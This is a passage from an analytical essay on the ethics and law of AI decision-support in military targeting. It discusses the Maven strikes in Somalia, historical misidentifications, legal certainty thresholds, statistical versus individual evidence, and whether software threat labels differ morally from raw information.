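Most of the additional civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, an increase small enough that it could have arisen by chance.

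Looser rules for strikes are a strong rival explanation for the rest. The Intercept (2020) reported that Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules applied throughout the later period but only to the last nine months or so of the earlier one. Even without Maven, one would expect such a change to lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that the Pentagon discloses too little about which strikes used AI to support firm conclusions about AI's role.

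Maven may have contributed to the 35 deaths as well as the 19. If the software helped staff find targets faster, it may have been one reason for the larger number of strikes. Dividing deaths by strikes would hide that effect. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules, but only the military has the records to do this.

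The investigation better supports its more modest claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Advocates of such systems often predict more precise attacks, but any improvement was too small to show in these figures. Maven could still have helped if the looser rules would have caused even more deaths without it.

Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions in Somalia since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while the American military has confirmed five deaths. US Africa Command, which is responsible for operations there, tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in 2018 and judged two credible, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019). The same article suggests that the command may have counted every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant. If it did, mistaken identifications would not appear in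 its records. In 2025 the command reported, without mentioning Maven, that it had opened a new investigation into a strike near El Burr on 1 April 2018 after receiving information from civil society organisations.

Shabibi's clearest evidence about an individual attack comes from Syria, where American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in October 2019. During the raid, most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the Intercept's version of the investigation, reports that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim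 and never released the results of a second review.

As Shabibi describes it, the software only detected a vehicle, much like the outline around the man on the roof. The commander seems to have judged the vehicle a threat himself, but he might never have looked at it without the detection. A system can therefore contribute to a wrongful death without labelling anyone a threat, by drawing attention to someone when everyone is looking for enemies.

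### How identifications escaped checking

| Case | Source of the wrong identification | Evidence against it | Why nobody corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crew members | Recorded altitude and civilian transponder code | People repeated a spoken label, and the main screens did not show altitude |
| Patriot, 2003 | Classification software | A flight path that would soon have changed; the limited Iraqi threat | Crews had little time and had learned to trust the system |
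| Kabul, 2021 | Analysts watching video | Innocent explanations for each act; a child at the house | The team shared one suspicion |
| Minab, 2026 | An old entry in a target database | Satellite images, public websites and an analyst's note | The note was in another system, and commanders reportedly bypassed alerts |
| Somalia, 2017–2019 | Unknown for most strikes | Local reports of civilian deaths | The military rarely discloses whether AI was involved |

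On the Vincennes, in Kabul and at Minab, correct data existed before the attack, but people still supplied or kept the wrong label. This counts against the idea that a system is safe if it only gives information. The information has to reach the person who decides, in a form she can use in the time she has, and she has to be willing to change her mind.

These cases are a handful of notorious mistakes, and nobody has counted the attacks that a label or a set of raw data prevented, so they don't show that machine labels are as safe as human ones. Software may also add its own dangers. An overly broad classification rule affects every battery that uses it, whereas a crew member's error about a transponder affected one ship. The old database at Minab posed a similar danger even though people had filled it in, because a single entry could pass from person to person without anyone reassessing it.

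If the designers of these systems had removed every machine-made threat label and changed nothing else, the Vincennes crew would still have called the airliner an F-14, the analysts in Kabul would still have suspected Ahmadi, and the Minab site would still have been on its list. The Patriot crews might have held fire, but they would have had about a minute to identify a fast-moving radar track themselves.

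## How sure an attacker must be, and whether statistics can suffice

Even if the 87% figure is perfectly calibrated, there is a 13% chance that the man on the roof is a civilian. To decide whether she may attack, the operator also needs to know how large a risk of killing a civilian she can justify.

On the usual moral account, soldiers may kill enemy combatants because combatants, by taking part in the fighting, have lost the right not to be killed. Civilians keep that right even if they are labelled as threats. Attacking a civilian who is mending a water pipe wrongs him, however strong the evidence against him looked.

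Philosophers therefore judge an attack in two ways, which Chapa describes in Derek Parfit's terms. An act can be permissible in the "fact-relative" sense, given everything that is true, or in the "evidence-relative" sense, given what the person could know at the time. Killing the man with the pipe is wrong in the first sense but may be permissible in the second. Only the evidence-relative standard can guide the operator, because she has to act before she knows all the facts. Applying it, however, requires deciding how much evidence is enough.

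### What the law requires

The main legal rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. Article 50(1) requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. Neither rule gives a percentage for how certain the attacker must be. By April 2010, 169 states had joined the treaty, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States and Israel have not joined, but customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding, also forbids them to attack civilians.

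Article 50(1) can hardly mean that any doubt rules out an attack, since soldiers almost never have complete certainty. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, point out that states have always attacked some targets despite doubt. The diplomats who drafted the treaty left open how much doubt should rule out an attack. They rejected a proposal from Belgium and Britain to protect a person whose status was in doubt until there were reasonable grounds to think he was about to commit a hostile act.

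Governments have since tried to make the rule more precise. Britain's military manual applies it only when there is "substantial doubt" and says that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had to have "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. An operator who knows there is an 87% probability that a target is legitimate still can't tell from these phrases whether she may fire.

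From 2015 to 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law presumes anyone to be a civilian. The 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), by the law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, criticises the change for going further than the treaty. They argue that Article 50(1) applies only once there is doubt, whereas the new manual presumes from the start that everyone is a civilian.

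This difference could matter for what a system displays. If the rule applies only when the operator has doubts, the word "hostile" alone may keep her from having any, while "Hostile, 87%" gives her an explicit reason for doubt. A force could then avoid the rule by leaving the number off the screen. If she must start by presuming that a person is a civilian, she needs enough information to overcome that presumption whether or not she feels unsure. On this point the American wording seems better suited to software, even if Nasu and Watts are right that it departs from the treaty.

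The duty to verify a target is separate from how much doubt is acceptable. If an officer has an hour to spare and a second camera could show whether the object is a pipe, a 95% probability doesn't excuse him from using the camera. The ICRC notes that people often disagree about which precautions are "feasible", and that the importance and urgency of a target can affect what is feasible. Staffing affects this too. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams meant to limit civilian harm. A government that cuts the staff who could check a target shouldn't be allowed to argue that checking was impossible.

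### Weighing the two mistakes

Schmitt and Schauss think the certainty required varies from case to case because the law balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns, so an attacker may accept more uncertainty about a more valuable target. Under their formula, which they warn against applying mechanically, an attack is lawful if the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the harm from a mistake, multiplied by the probability of that harm.

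A simpler version shows how this works. Let *p* be the probability that the man is a combatant, B the benefit of stopping a combatant and C the cost of wrongly killing a civilian. An attack has an expected benefit of *p*B and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C. If holding fire counts as zero, the operator should attack only when *p*B is greater than (1 − *p*)C, which means:

*p* > C / (B + C)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If C is nine times B, the threshold is 90%, so the operator may not attack at 87%. If C is 99 times B, it is 99%. The rule applies expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes as the orthodox theory of decisions under uncertainty outside ethics.

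Schmitt and Schauss's formula reduces to this rule if killing the target is certain to achieve the attack's purpose. (The chance that the weapon kills the person it hits appears on both sides, so it cancels out.) But the formula also includes the possibility that a death achieves nothing, for example because the enemy quickly replaces a dead commander. If killing the man has a 50% chance of achieving its purpose, the expected benefit halves, and the threshold rises from 90% to about 95%.

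B therefore depends on what the man would do if he lived. A fighter who is aiming at a patrol may be about to kill several people, while a low-ranking member asleep at home may never harm anyone. Schmitt and Schauss accept that uncertainty that would be tolerable for an important target might rule out an attack on a low-level fighter. By their reasoning, a force that starts attacking junior members should demand a higher probability than it did for senior ones. According to Abraham's sources, Israeli officers instead checked the junior operatives on Lavender's lists far less than they had checked senior ones.

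An operator also can't apply any threshold until she knows whether the stated probability is the chance that a man belongs to an armed group or the chance that he has a combat function in it. Schmitt and Schauss think a force may attack any member of an organised armed group, whereas the ICRC thinks membership makes someone targetable only if he has a continuous combat function. If there is an 87% chance that the man belongs to the group, and 70% of members like him have such a function, the chance that he is a lawful target on the ICRC's view is only 61%.

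The simple rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the probability is 95%, B is 1 and C is 9. Attacking now has an expected value of 0.5, so the rule permits it. But if ten minutes of watching would settle whether the man is a combatant, and he has a 70% chance of still being there, waiting has an expected value of about 0.67. Waiting is better as long as the chance that he stays is above 53%, assuming he can't hurt anyone in the meantime. This gives a moral reason for the duty to verify, because a probability above the threshold only shows that attacking is better than letting the man go.

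### A minimum that no target can lower

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rejects this kind of balancing. He argues that it would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably civilians, and the formula does permit this in some cases. Suppose C is nine times the benefit of stopping an ordinary fighter. If stopping a certain commander brings ten times that benefit, the threshold for someone who may be the commander falls to 47%. If it brings 81 times that benefit, the threshold is 10%, and the operator may kill someone who has a 90% chance of being a civilian.

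Raising C, as someone who favours balancing might suggest, would not solve the problem, because at any fixed value of C the threshold would still fall below 50% for a sufficiently important target. To prevent this, C would have to rise whenever B did, even though the civilian's life is worth the same whoever the soldiers mistake him for.

Haque instead sets a minimum: soldiers must reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on the consequences of a mistake, but he treats killing an innocent person as worse than failing to prevent a death. Schmitt and Schauss describe his example of three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, soldiers need the highest level of confidence in Haque's scheme that they are insurgents. If the men seem about to attack a similar number of people, a lower level is enough, and if they seem about to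 attack many more, reasonable belief is enough. For planned killings of people who pose no immediate threat, Haque usually requires conclusive reason to believe that they are combatants.

Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, agrees that there should be a minimum but thinks it should depend on evidence instead of belief. She proposes the "preponderance of the evidence", the standard in many civil trials, which usually means more likely than not. She also thinks that once this minimum is met, giving extra weight to the wrongness of killing counts it twice. Her standard suits the roof case in one respect, because an operator may sincerely believe a label for bad reasons. But 51% is a very low standard for a planned attack on a man who is threatening nobody, and it would permit a policy under which almost half of those killed were civilians.

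Haque's minimum seems right at least for intentional attacks on individuals. Below it, the operator would be aiming at someone who is probably a civilian, however useful the attack would be if that person turned out to be a combatant. It is much harder to establish how far above that minimum the required certainty should be, and neither Haque nor Schmitt and Schauss give a number.

### Ten civilians in a hundred

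Many deontologists, who think that some acts are wrong even if they produce better results overall, object to the calculation itself. They hold that the man's right to life limits what others may do to him, whatever the benefits. But a strict version of this view is hard to apply when nobody knows whether he still has that right. If killing a civilian is infinitely bad, C/(B + C) becomes 100%, and soldiers may never attack anyone.

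An absolutist can avoid this by permitting small risks, for example any attack with at most a 10% chance of killing a civilian. The difficulty, as Michael Huemer shows in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), is that such a limit can permit each of two actions but forbid doing both. Two independent attacks, each with a 10% chance of killing a civilian, together have a 19% chance of killing at least one. If no one may take a risk above 10%, each attack is allowed, but carrying out both is not.

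If a force attacks 100 people who each have a 90% chance of being combatants, it should expect to kill ten civilians. If the mistakes are independent, it is almost certain to kill at least one. The operator sees one man and a 10% risk, but the commander who writes the rule authorises all 100 attacks and can expect about ten wrongful deaths. This is consistent with the C/(B + C) rule, under which stopping 90 combatants justifies killing ten civilians. Someone who finds that unacceptable has reason to reject the 90% rule, even if each attack looked reasonable on its own.

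The law allows some attacks that commanders expect to kill civilians, provided the deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. But those civilians are bystanders, whereas the force deliberately aimed at the ten in this example. A planner who estimates how many neighbours each strike will kill, but assumes that every target is a combatant, leaves these ten out of the count.

Seth Lazar offers deontologists a way to keep the calculation without treating the violation of a right as an ordinary harm. *In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) argues that a fixed threshold, like the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt", faces insurmountable problems. Lazar finds it more promising to build deontological principles into decision theory, and he argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the theory's basic principles shouldn't put deontologists off. In the roof case, C could then include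 the wrong of violating the man's right as well as the loss of his life.

In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) suggests that this wrong also depends on the risk. A demolition worker named Allie blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she had good reason to think that the chance of anyone being there was 1%. In another, she had heard a voice that might have been a television, and her evidence put the chance at 80%. Lazar argues that Allie wrongs Bruce more seriously in the second version. By going ahead at 80%, she treats avoiding an innocent person's death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit from the demolition, and she makes Bruce's safety depend more on luck.

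By the same reasoning, an operator who attacks a person 87% likely to be a combatant treats avoiding a civilian's death as worth at most 6.7 times as much as stopping a combatant. At 60%, the figure is 1.5. If Lazar is right, C also grows as the evidence gets weaker, so a calculation that uses one value for C will be too permissive at low probabilities. His point about luck applies especially to software, because a force that sets a 60% threshold has decided in advance to endanger every civilian who scores above it.

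### Statistics about a group and evidence about a person

A long debate about courtroom evidence suggests that the source of a probability may matter as well as its size. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a woman who crashes while avoiding a recklessly driven taxi. She can't tell which company it belonged to, but six in ten taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab. This makes it more likely than not that a Red Cab taxi caused the crash, yet most people think a court shouldn't make the company pay on this evidence alone. They would be much more willing to rely on a witness who saw a red taxi, even though witnesses make mistakes.

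Suppose 100 men remain in a compound, 90 of them fighters and 10 trapped civilians. One man walks out, and the attacker knows nothing else about him. In a second case, an observer reports that a man fired at a patrol, and such reports are right 90% of the time. The probability is 90% in both cases, but many people would find it harder to justify shooting the man who walked out.

Thomson explains the difference by causation. On her account, individual evidence has an appropriate causal connection with the fact it is supposed to establish. If a man fired a rifle, his firing helps explain why the observer reported it. But his being a fighter explains little, if anything, about why 90 of the 100 men in the compound are fighters.

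David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher propose a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They ask whether the evidence would probably have been different if the accusation were false. If the second man hadn't fired, the observer probably wouldn't have reported him, but almost everything known about the group would be the same if the man from the compound were a civilian.

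Enoch and his co-authors connect this sensitivity with incentives and don't think courts should value it for its own sake. If courts punish people because of the group they belong to, a person gains little protection by obeying the law. The same reasoning applies in war. A civilian who can avoid attack by staying out of the fighting has a reason to stay out and some control over his own safety. He loses both that reason and that control if the force attacks men of his age in his district.

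In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires a kind of knowledge, and that a person who lacks it hasn't ruled out the relevant ways of being wrong. She also thinks we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that someone may be an exception to a statistical generalisation. The figures for the compound don't help an operator rule out that a particular man is an exception, because they imply that ten of the men are.

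These arguments don't fully carry over from courts to war. A court judges what someone has already done and can usually acquit him without anyone dying, while a soldier may have to prevent an attack in the next few seconds. If the man walking out of the compound reaches for something under his coat, it would be unreasonable to demand the proof a court needs. But when a force plans to attack a man at home that night, the comparison is closer, because he is threatening no one at that moment and staff have time to look for evidence about what he has done.

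### Phone records, age, location and a weapon in use

Most of the evidence in a targeting system falls somewhere between the compound and the eyewitness.

| Evidence | How a civilian could produce it | Connection with his own conduct |
|---|---|---|
| He is a man of fighting age | By being that age | None |
| He lives in a district that fighters control | By having his home there or being unable to leave | Very weak |
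| He often phones known fighters | By being a relative, shopkeeper or journalist | Moderate, depending on what they discuss |
| He carries a rifle | By guarding his house | Stronger, but he may have no part in the war |
| He fires at a patrol | Only if the observer misidentifies him or what he is doing | Direct |

If an analyst hears a man order someone by phone to plant a bomb, the recording is evidence of his own conduct. But if software flags him because his calls and movements resemble those of known militants, the evidence is mainly about what people with those patterns tend to be like. Documents that The Intercept published in 2015 describe an American program, SKYNET, that looked for such patterns in Pakistani phone records. They give Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, as an example of someone the program picked out. Zaidan interviewed militants for his work, so his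 travel and contacts could easily resemble a courier's. The documents don't show that anyone was attacked because of a SKYNET score.

Evidence of a man's conduct can still be wrong. *Warriors and War Algorithms* (Thorne, 2020) recounts a case described by Lucas Kunce, a Marine who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. Kunce's team killed a civilian who they believed was throwing a grenade, but he was holding a shoe. Thorne argues that AI could help prevent such mistakes by improving identification. On the view that Thomson, Enoch and Moss share, this would be a good use of software, because a program that distinguishes a shoe from a grenade examines what this particular man is doing.

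### Signature strikes

American drone attacks provide a precedent for killing people because they fit a pattern. In a "personality strike", the attacker knows who the target is. In a "signature strike", the attacker doesn't know people's names but targets them because their behaviour or circumstances resemble those of militants. The United States began using signature strikes widely in Pakistan in 2008, under President George W. Bush, and continued under President Barack Obama.

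The New York Times reported in 2012 that State Department officials had complained that the CIA's criteria for signatures were too lax. According to the paper, officials joked that the CIA saw three men doing jumping jacks as a terrorist training camp. Men loading fertiliser into a truck might be bomb-makers or farmers.

In *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* (2013), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that the lawfulness of a signature strike depends on the signature. If people are transporting weapons for an armed group or handling explosives for an attack, their behaviour can make them lawful targets, even if nobody knows their names. Being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity cannot make someone a lawful target, and neither can merely associating with militants. A force can therefore have individual evidence against someone without knowing who he is, and it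 still needs such evidence when it does know his name.

Systems like Lavender are harder to assess than signature strikes in one important respect. An officer who orders a signature strike can at least state the signature, so a lawyer can ask whether it describes participation in the fighting. If the officer sees only a name and a score of 87 from a trained model, she can't tell whether the score rests mainly on weapons deliveries or on the man's age, address and relatives.

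A strict standard doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In January 2015, an American strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said that, after hundreds of hours of surveillance, the force had been nearly certain that no civilians were present. "Near certainty" described officials' confidence, which was misplaced. The attackers had evidence about the compound but not about everyone inside it.

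### The reply that all identification is probabilistic

A defender of statistical targeting can reply that every identification depends on generalisations. An observer's report is evidence only because such reports are usually right, and a uniform is evidence only because most people who wear one are soldiers. *The Suspected Combatant Problem* (2026), a conference paper, argues that targeting decisions are inherently imperfect and that some critics of military AI wrongly treat perfect identification as the normal standard. It adds that demanding too much certainty could prevent a force with a just cause from fighting effectively.

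This reply refutes the idea that individual evidence is certain while statistics are not. It also shows that insisting on individual evidence can lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose a force could choose its targets from observers' reports that are right 90% of the time or from patterns that are right 99% of the time. In 1,000 attacks, it would kill about 100 civilians using the reports and 10 using the patterns. It would be hard to justify the 90 additional deaths to the victims' families on the grounds that the reports had the right causal connection.

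But the reply doesn't show that all evidence is equivalent. Identifying soldiers by their uniforms also relies on a generalisation, but soldiers wear uniforms *because* they belong to an army, and a civilian can avoid attack by not wearing one. He can't stop being 25 years old or having a cousin who fights. The mistakes also affect different people, because observers' errors may be scattered across the population, while a pattern that fits journalists as well as couriers will endanger the same journalists every day.

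The sensible conclusion is to require individual evidence as well as a high probability, at least for planned attacks on people who pose no immediate threat. A force would then not have to choose between the observers and the patterns. It could use the patterns to decide whom to watch, and attack only if it then found evidence of what that person was doing. The requirement would let some fighters escape, and some of them would go on to kill people. It is easiest to justify when the force can keep watching, and hardest when the person may be about to fire.

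If the 87% on the operator's screen is based on the man's age, district and cousin's phone number, she has good reason to keep the camera on the roof. Before she attacks, she needs to find out what he is doing with the long object in his hands.

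## Whether labelling differs morally from informing

Suppose the software's label "hostile" reflects what the man on the roof is doing, and is right at least as often as the operator would be from the video alone. Some lawyers and philosophers think that giving her the label would still differ morally from giving her the video, because classifying a man as an enemy is a different kind of act from describing him. Others think labels differ from information only in degree, and that the real worry is how people respond to them.

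Better testing and training could make labels acceptable if they are dangerous only because operators trust them too much. But if labelling is a different kind of act from informing, using even a perfect label could be wrong.

### Systems that recommend and systems that inform

In a 2023 article on proportionality, the international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock distinguishes systems that recommend a decision from those that supply information a commander can use in deciding. Proportionality is the rule against attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians, and a system could recommend a decision by predicting that an attack would comply with it.

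Woodcock argues that recommendation systems are unfit for proportionality judgements. A commander has to judge the particular case, whereas machine learning compares it with patterns in past data. The commander also has to weigh things that have no common unit, such as twelve civilian deaths and one destroyed radar. The law relies here on what a reasonable commander would conclude, which officers learn to judge through training and shared experience. The judgement also requires someone to value human life, and Woodcock thinks software can't do that.

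Woodcock criticises information systems too. They may fail in conditions unlike those in their training data, they may repeat old biases, and a commander often can't find out why a system selected one fact over another. She sees selecting information as already a social judgement, one that shapes the commander's legal reasoning.

A threat label falls between these two classes. It proposes no action, but "combatant" is a legal category as well as a description. One of Woodcock's examples of an information system indicates how many civilians are in an area and whether particular people there are combatants. Suppose a commander wants to attack a man in a house with four other people. If all four are civilians, she has to justify four expected civilian deaths. If the software labels three of them combatants, she still does the weighing herself but has to justify only one.

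An older distinction in computer ethics has a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2004) recounts that Friedman and Kahn (1992) separated "closed-loop" systems, which make decisions and carry them out, from "open-loop" systems, which recommend an action that a person may reject. They favoured open-loop designs because these keep people actively making decisions and make it harder to blame a computer, which cannot be responsible for anything. All five screens in the roof case pass this test, because none of them fires the weapon.

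But people can come to treat a system's advice as a decision out of habit. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, draws on Friedman and Kahn's work to discuss APACHE, hospital software that helps doctors judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended using it only for consultation. Cummings warns that if its predictions keep proving accurate, overworked staff may start to follow them by default. The system would then be closed-loop in practice, even though a doctor still ended the treatment. The label "futile" is much like "hostile", since anyone who accepts either has little left to decide.

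Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, argued that evidence of how computers actually perform should play a significant part in deciding what to let them do. A hospital can check how many patients APACHE got wrong, and a force can sometimes check who the people it labelled hostile really were. Such evidence can show how often software applies a category correctly, but not whom the category should include.

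### Is "hostile" a verdict?

A camera can record that a man is holding something long, and another sensor might establish that it is metal, but no sensor can measure whether he counts as hostile, because that depends on whom the force may attack. A man who belongs to an armed group but only cooks for it is a lawful target on Schmitt and Schauss's view of membership but not on the ICRC's. Two forces could therefore watch the same video of him and correctly apply different labels under their own rules.

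In Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, similarly distinguished automation that presents facts from automation that makes a judgement, and said he was less comfortable with the second. He gave "is that person a combatant?" as an example of a question that machines weren't very good at answering.

The project in that article, URSA, was a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA to help troops find hostile forces in cities. Its software was meant never to label anyone a threat. In an article that AIPressRoom republished, Williams, one of the project's advisers, gave as a reason that no court had said a machine may designate a person a threat. He added that no court had forbidden it either, and that other military users might read the law less cautiously. DARPA had also wanted URSA to work out people's intentions,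 but the advisers persuaded it to drop the idea.

The best reply is that machines already apply legal categories without much controversy. A speed camera identifies drivers who have broken the law, although it measures only their speed. Anyone can check the result by comparing the recorded speed with the limit. Woodcock herself uses speed limits as an example of a rule that people can apply objectively, unlike a standard such as proportionality, which requires discretion. Some targeting questions, such as whether a tank belongs to the enemy's army, resemble the speed limit. Deciding whether a man in ordinary clothes is taking part in the fighting often requires much more judgement.

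The verdict argument is therefore strongest when the category requires discretion and the operator can't see which facts led to the label. It doesn't rule out every use of software to apply a legal category.

The argument also struggles to explain why protective labels seem acceptable. If the software put "civilian" beside the child in the stairwell, few people would object, yet "civilian" is as much a legal category as "hostile". A defender of the argument can reply that the law presumes people to be civilians when there is doubt, so "civilian" leaves their protection in place, while "hostile" takes it away, which only a person should do. This is a good reply, but it moves the objection from the label to the decision to act on it.

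### Judging the man or judging the machine

An operator who has only the video has to work out what the man is doing. If software labels him a threat, she can instead ask how often the software is right, which she could answer without looking at him. Critics worry that she will judge the software's reliability instead of the man.

But soldiers have always relied on other people's classifications. A spotter radios "enemy on the roof", and the officer has to decide how far to trust him. The captain of the Vincennes relied on his crew in the same way. If acting on someone else's label were always wrong, armies could hardly fight.

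Heller (2023) defends autonomous weapons against critics who think that only humans should make targeting decisions. He argues that these critics imagine a person who sees accurately, reasons well and isn't overcome by fear or anger. Psychological research gives a much worse picture of people in combat. His argument also applies to labelling people as threats, because an exhausted operator watching grainy video may have little judgement worth protecting from the software's influence.

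Woodcock rejects comparisons of how well humans and machines comply with the law. She thinks they confuse an algorithm's output with human judgement and treat the law as if only results mattered, when it also requires a certain quality of decision. Her argument is more convincing for judging proportionality than for identifying an object as a pipe or a rifle. The identification has a correct answer, and the main reason to want a careful person to look at the object is that they might get it right.

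A label from a human spotter can still have advantages over one from a classifier. The spotter knows that someone may die because of what he reports. The operator can also ask him what he saw, and he may admit that he saw a long object but no trigger. The operator usually can't question a classifier this way.

But these advantages depend on being able to reach the spotter. An officer who read the old database entry for the Minab site in 2026 couldn't ask the people who had written it about the school. Software that highlights the part of the image that led to its label might tell an operator more than a database entry written by a human. So whether an operator can question a label matters more than whether a person or a machine produced it.

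### Giving a reason for the death

An operator who relied on the video might later explain that she killed the man because he was aiming a rifle at a patrol. One who relied on the label might only be able to say that the system had classified him as hostile. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target isn't verifying it, because she can't inspect the premises behind it.

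Woodcock thinks commanders need at least a basic understanding of how the system works, an explanation of why it produced the output, and a justification for how they used it. She doesn't require them to understand every technical detail. Courts and military investigators need much the same information to judge the attack afterwards.

Defenders of labels can answer that people often act reasonably on evidence they can't explain. A patient may take a drug because her doctor prescribed it, without knowing how it works. The operator could likewise say that the label had been right in 97 of 100 similar cases. That is a reason, and perhaps a better one than "he looked dangerous", which may be all an operator with only the video can offer.

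But the label's success rate is the same for everyone labelled. The operator would give the same explanation to the families of a fighter and of a man mending a water pipe, and neither family would learn from it what their relative did. If a force needs individual evidence for a planned attack, as the comparison with courtroom evidence suggests, a record of past accuracy can't replace it.

The operator may not need to have that evidence herself. If an analyst heard the man order a bombing, the operator might have good grounds to trust the analyst. The division of labour becomes troubling when everyone assumes that someone else has the reason. One former official suspected that in Israel even the people who prepare reports for commanders don't know whether a recommendation came from an algorithm. Where that happens, the label may be the only reason anyone has for treating a person as a threat.

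### What the man on the roof is owed

Some critics would object even if the label were always right and fully explained, because they think a person facing death is owed a judgement by someone who can understand what killing him means. The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted in Kahn's (2022) article on autonomous weapons, holds that letting an automated system decide to take a life violates human dignity. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2019) extends the concern to decision support. A machine may consider more data than a human judge, but it can't imagine itself in the place of the person it is judging.

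Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), develops this idea for judges and doctors. She starts from "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe people simply as human moral agents. When a decision will change someone's life, Susienka thinks, this respect requires a person to accept the decision as their own and to appreciate what it means for the individual affected. Someone who merely reports an AI's conclusion hasn't done this, even if every expert would agree with it. Susienka also objects that statistical judgements treat people as "kinds", for example when they are based on a person's postcode or parents' actions.

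In the roof case a person still decides, so Asaro's objection doesn't apply directly. Susienka's argument applies if the operator passes on the machine's conclusion without making a judgement of her own. B., the officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, seems to fit that description. An operator doesn't fit it if she sees the word "hostile", then watches the man for ten minutes and thinks about what she is about to do.

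It isn't clear how far Susienka's argument extends to war, which she sets apart from the cases she discusses. A judge has duties to a defendant, and a doctor to a patient, that a soldier doesn't have to an enemy. But soldiers have a duty to civilians, since the law requires them to take "constant care" to spare the civilian population. The operator doesn't know whether she owes the man that care, which gives her a reason to consider him individually at least until she has settled the question.

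A harder problem is that ordinary warfare rarely gives anyone this kind of attention. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't think about each soldier in it, so if dignity rules out the label, it may also rule out the artillery. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, note that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a human kills a combatant. They ask whether the objections to autonomous weapons differ from objections to long-distance weapons that humans guide.

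One could accept that conclusion, but the dignity objection also has a narrower version. The artillery crew attacks an enemy position without picking out any of the soldiers there. The operator has picked out one man, and whether she may kill him depends on facts about him. It is reasonable to think that a force that singles someone out owes him more individual attention than it owes each soldier in a trench. This version applies to named lists and to the man on the roof, but not to most conventional warfare.

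Raw video doesn't guarantee that attention either. Cummings describes interfaces as potential "moral buffers", which let people distance themselves from the harm they do. She attributes this partly to people treating the computer as an authority and partly to physical distance and screens. A label may add to the computer's authority, but an operator watching unlabelled video from another continent already works at a distance and through a screen.

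Other critics worry about what happens to operators over time. Schwarz, in *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2021), writes of the "de-skilled moral agent". Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, explain the worry that people who leave hard decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them. An operator who has followed labels for five years might be badly prepared when the system fails. This is a serious practical concern, but it depends on how much she relies on the labels and how often she practises without them, so it fits the view that labels and information differ in degree.

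### Every display selects something

Those who see only a difference of degree can also point out that no display is neutral. *The Machine Made Me Do It!*, a paper on the moral and legal agency of computer systems, notes that medical decision-support software frames a doctor's decision to varying degrees and can limit the doctor to the options its designers included. Targeting software also frames decisions, for example when it crops the water tank out of the video of the man on the roof.

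In that case the unlabelled display could be worse than the labelled one. An operator who sees "hostile" over the full video can notice the tank and reject the label, but one who sees only the man and the long object may think she is judging the facts for herself.

This shows that a force can't avoid moral responsibility for a display by leaving out the labels. It doesn't show that all displays are morally alike, because a difference of degree can still matter. The cropped video gives the operator a distorted picture and leaves her to draw her own conclusion, while the label gives her the conclusion. Either can lead to a wrongful death, but someone trying to prevent the error would have to look for it in a different place in each case.

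### The cost of leaving out an accurate label

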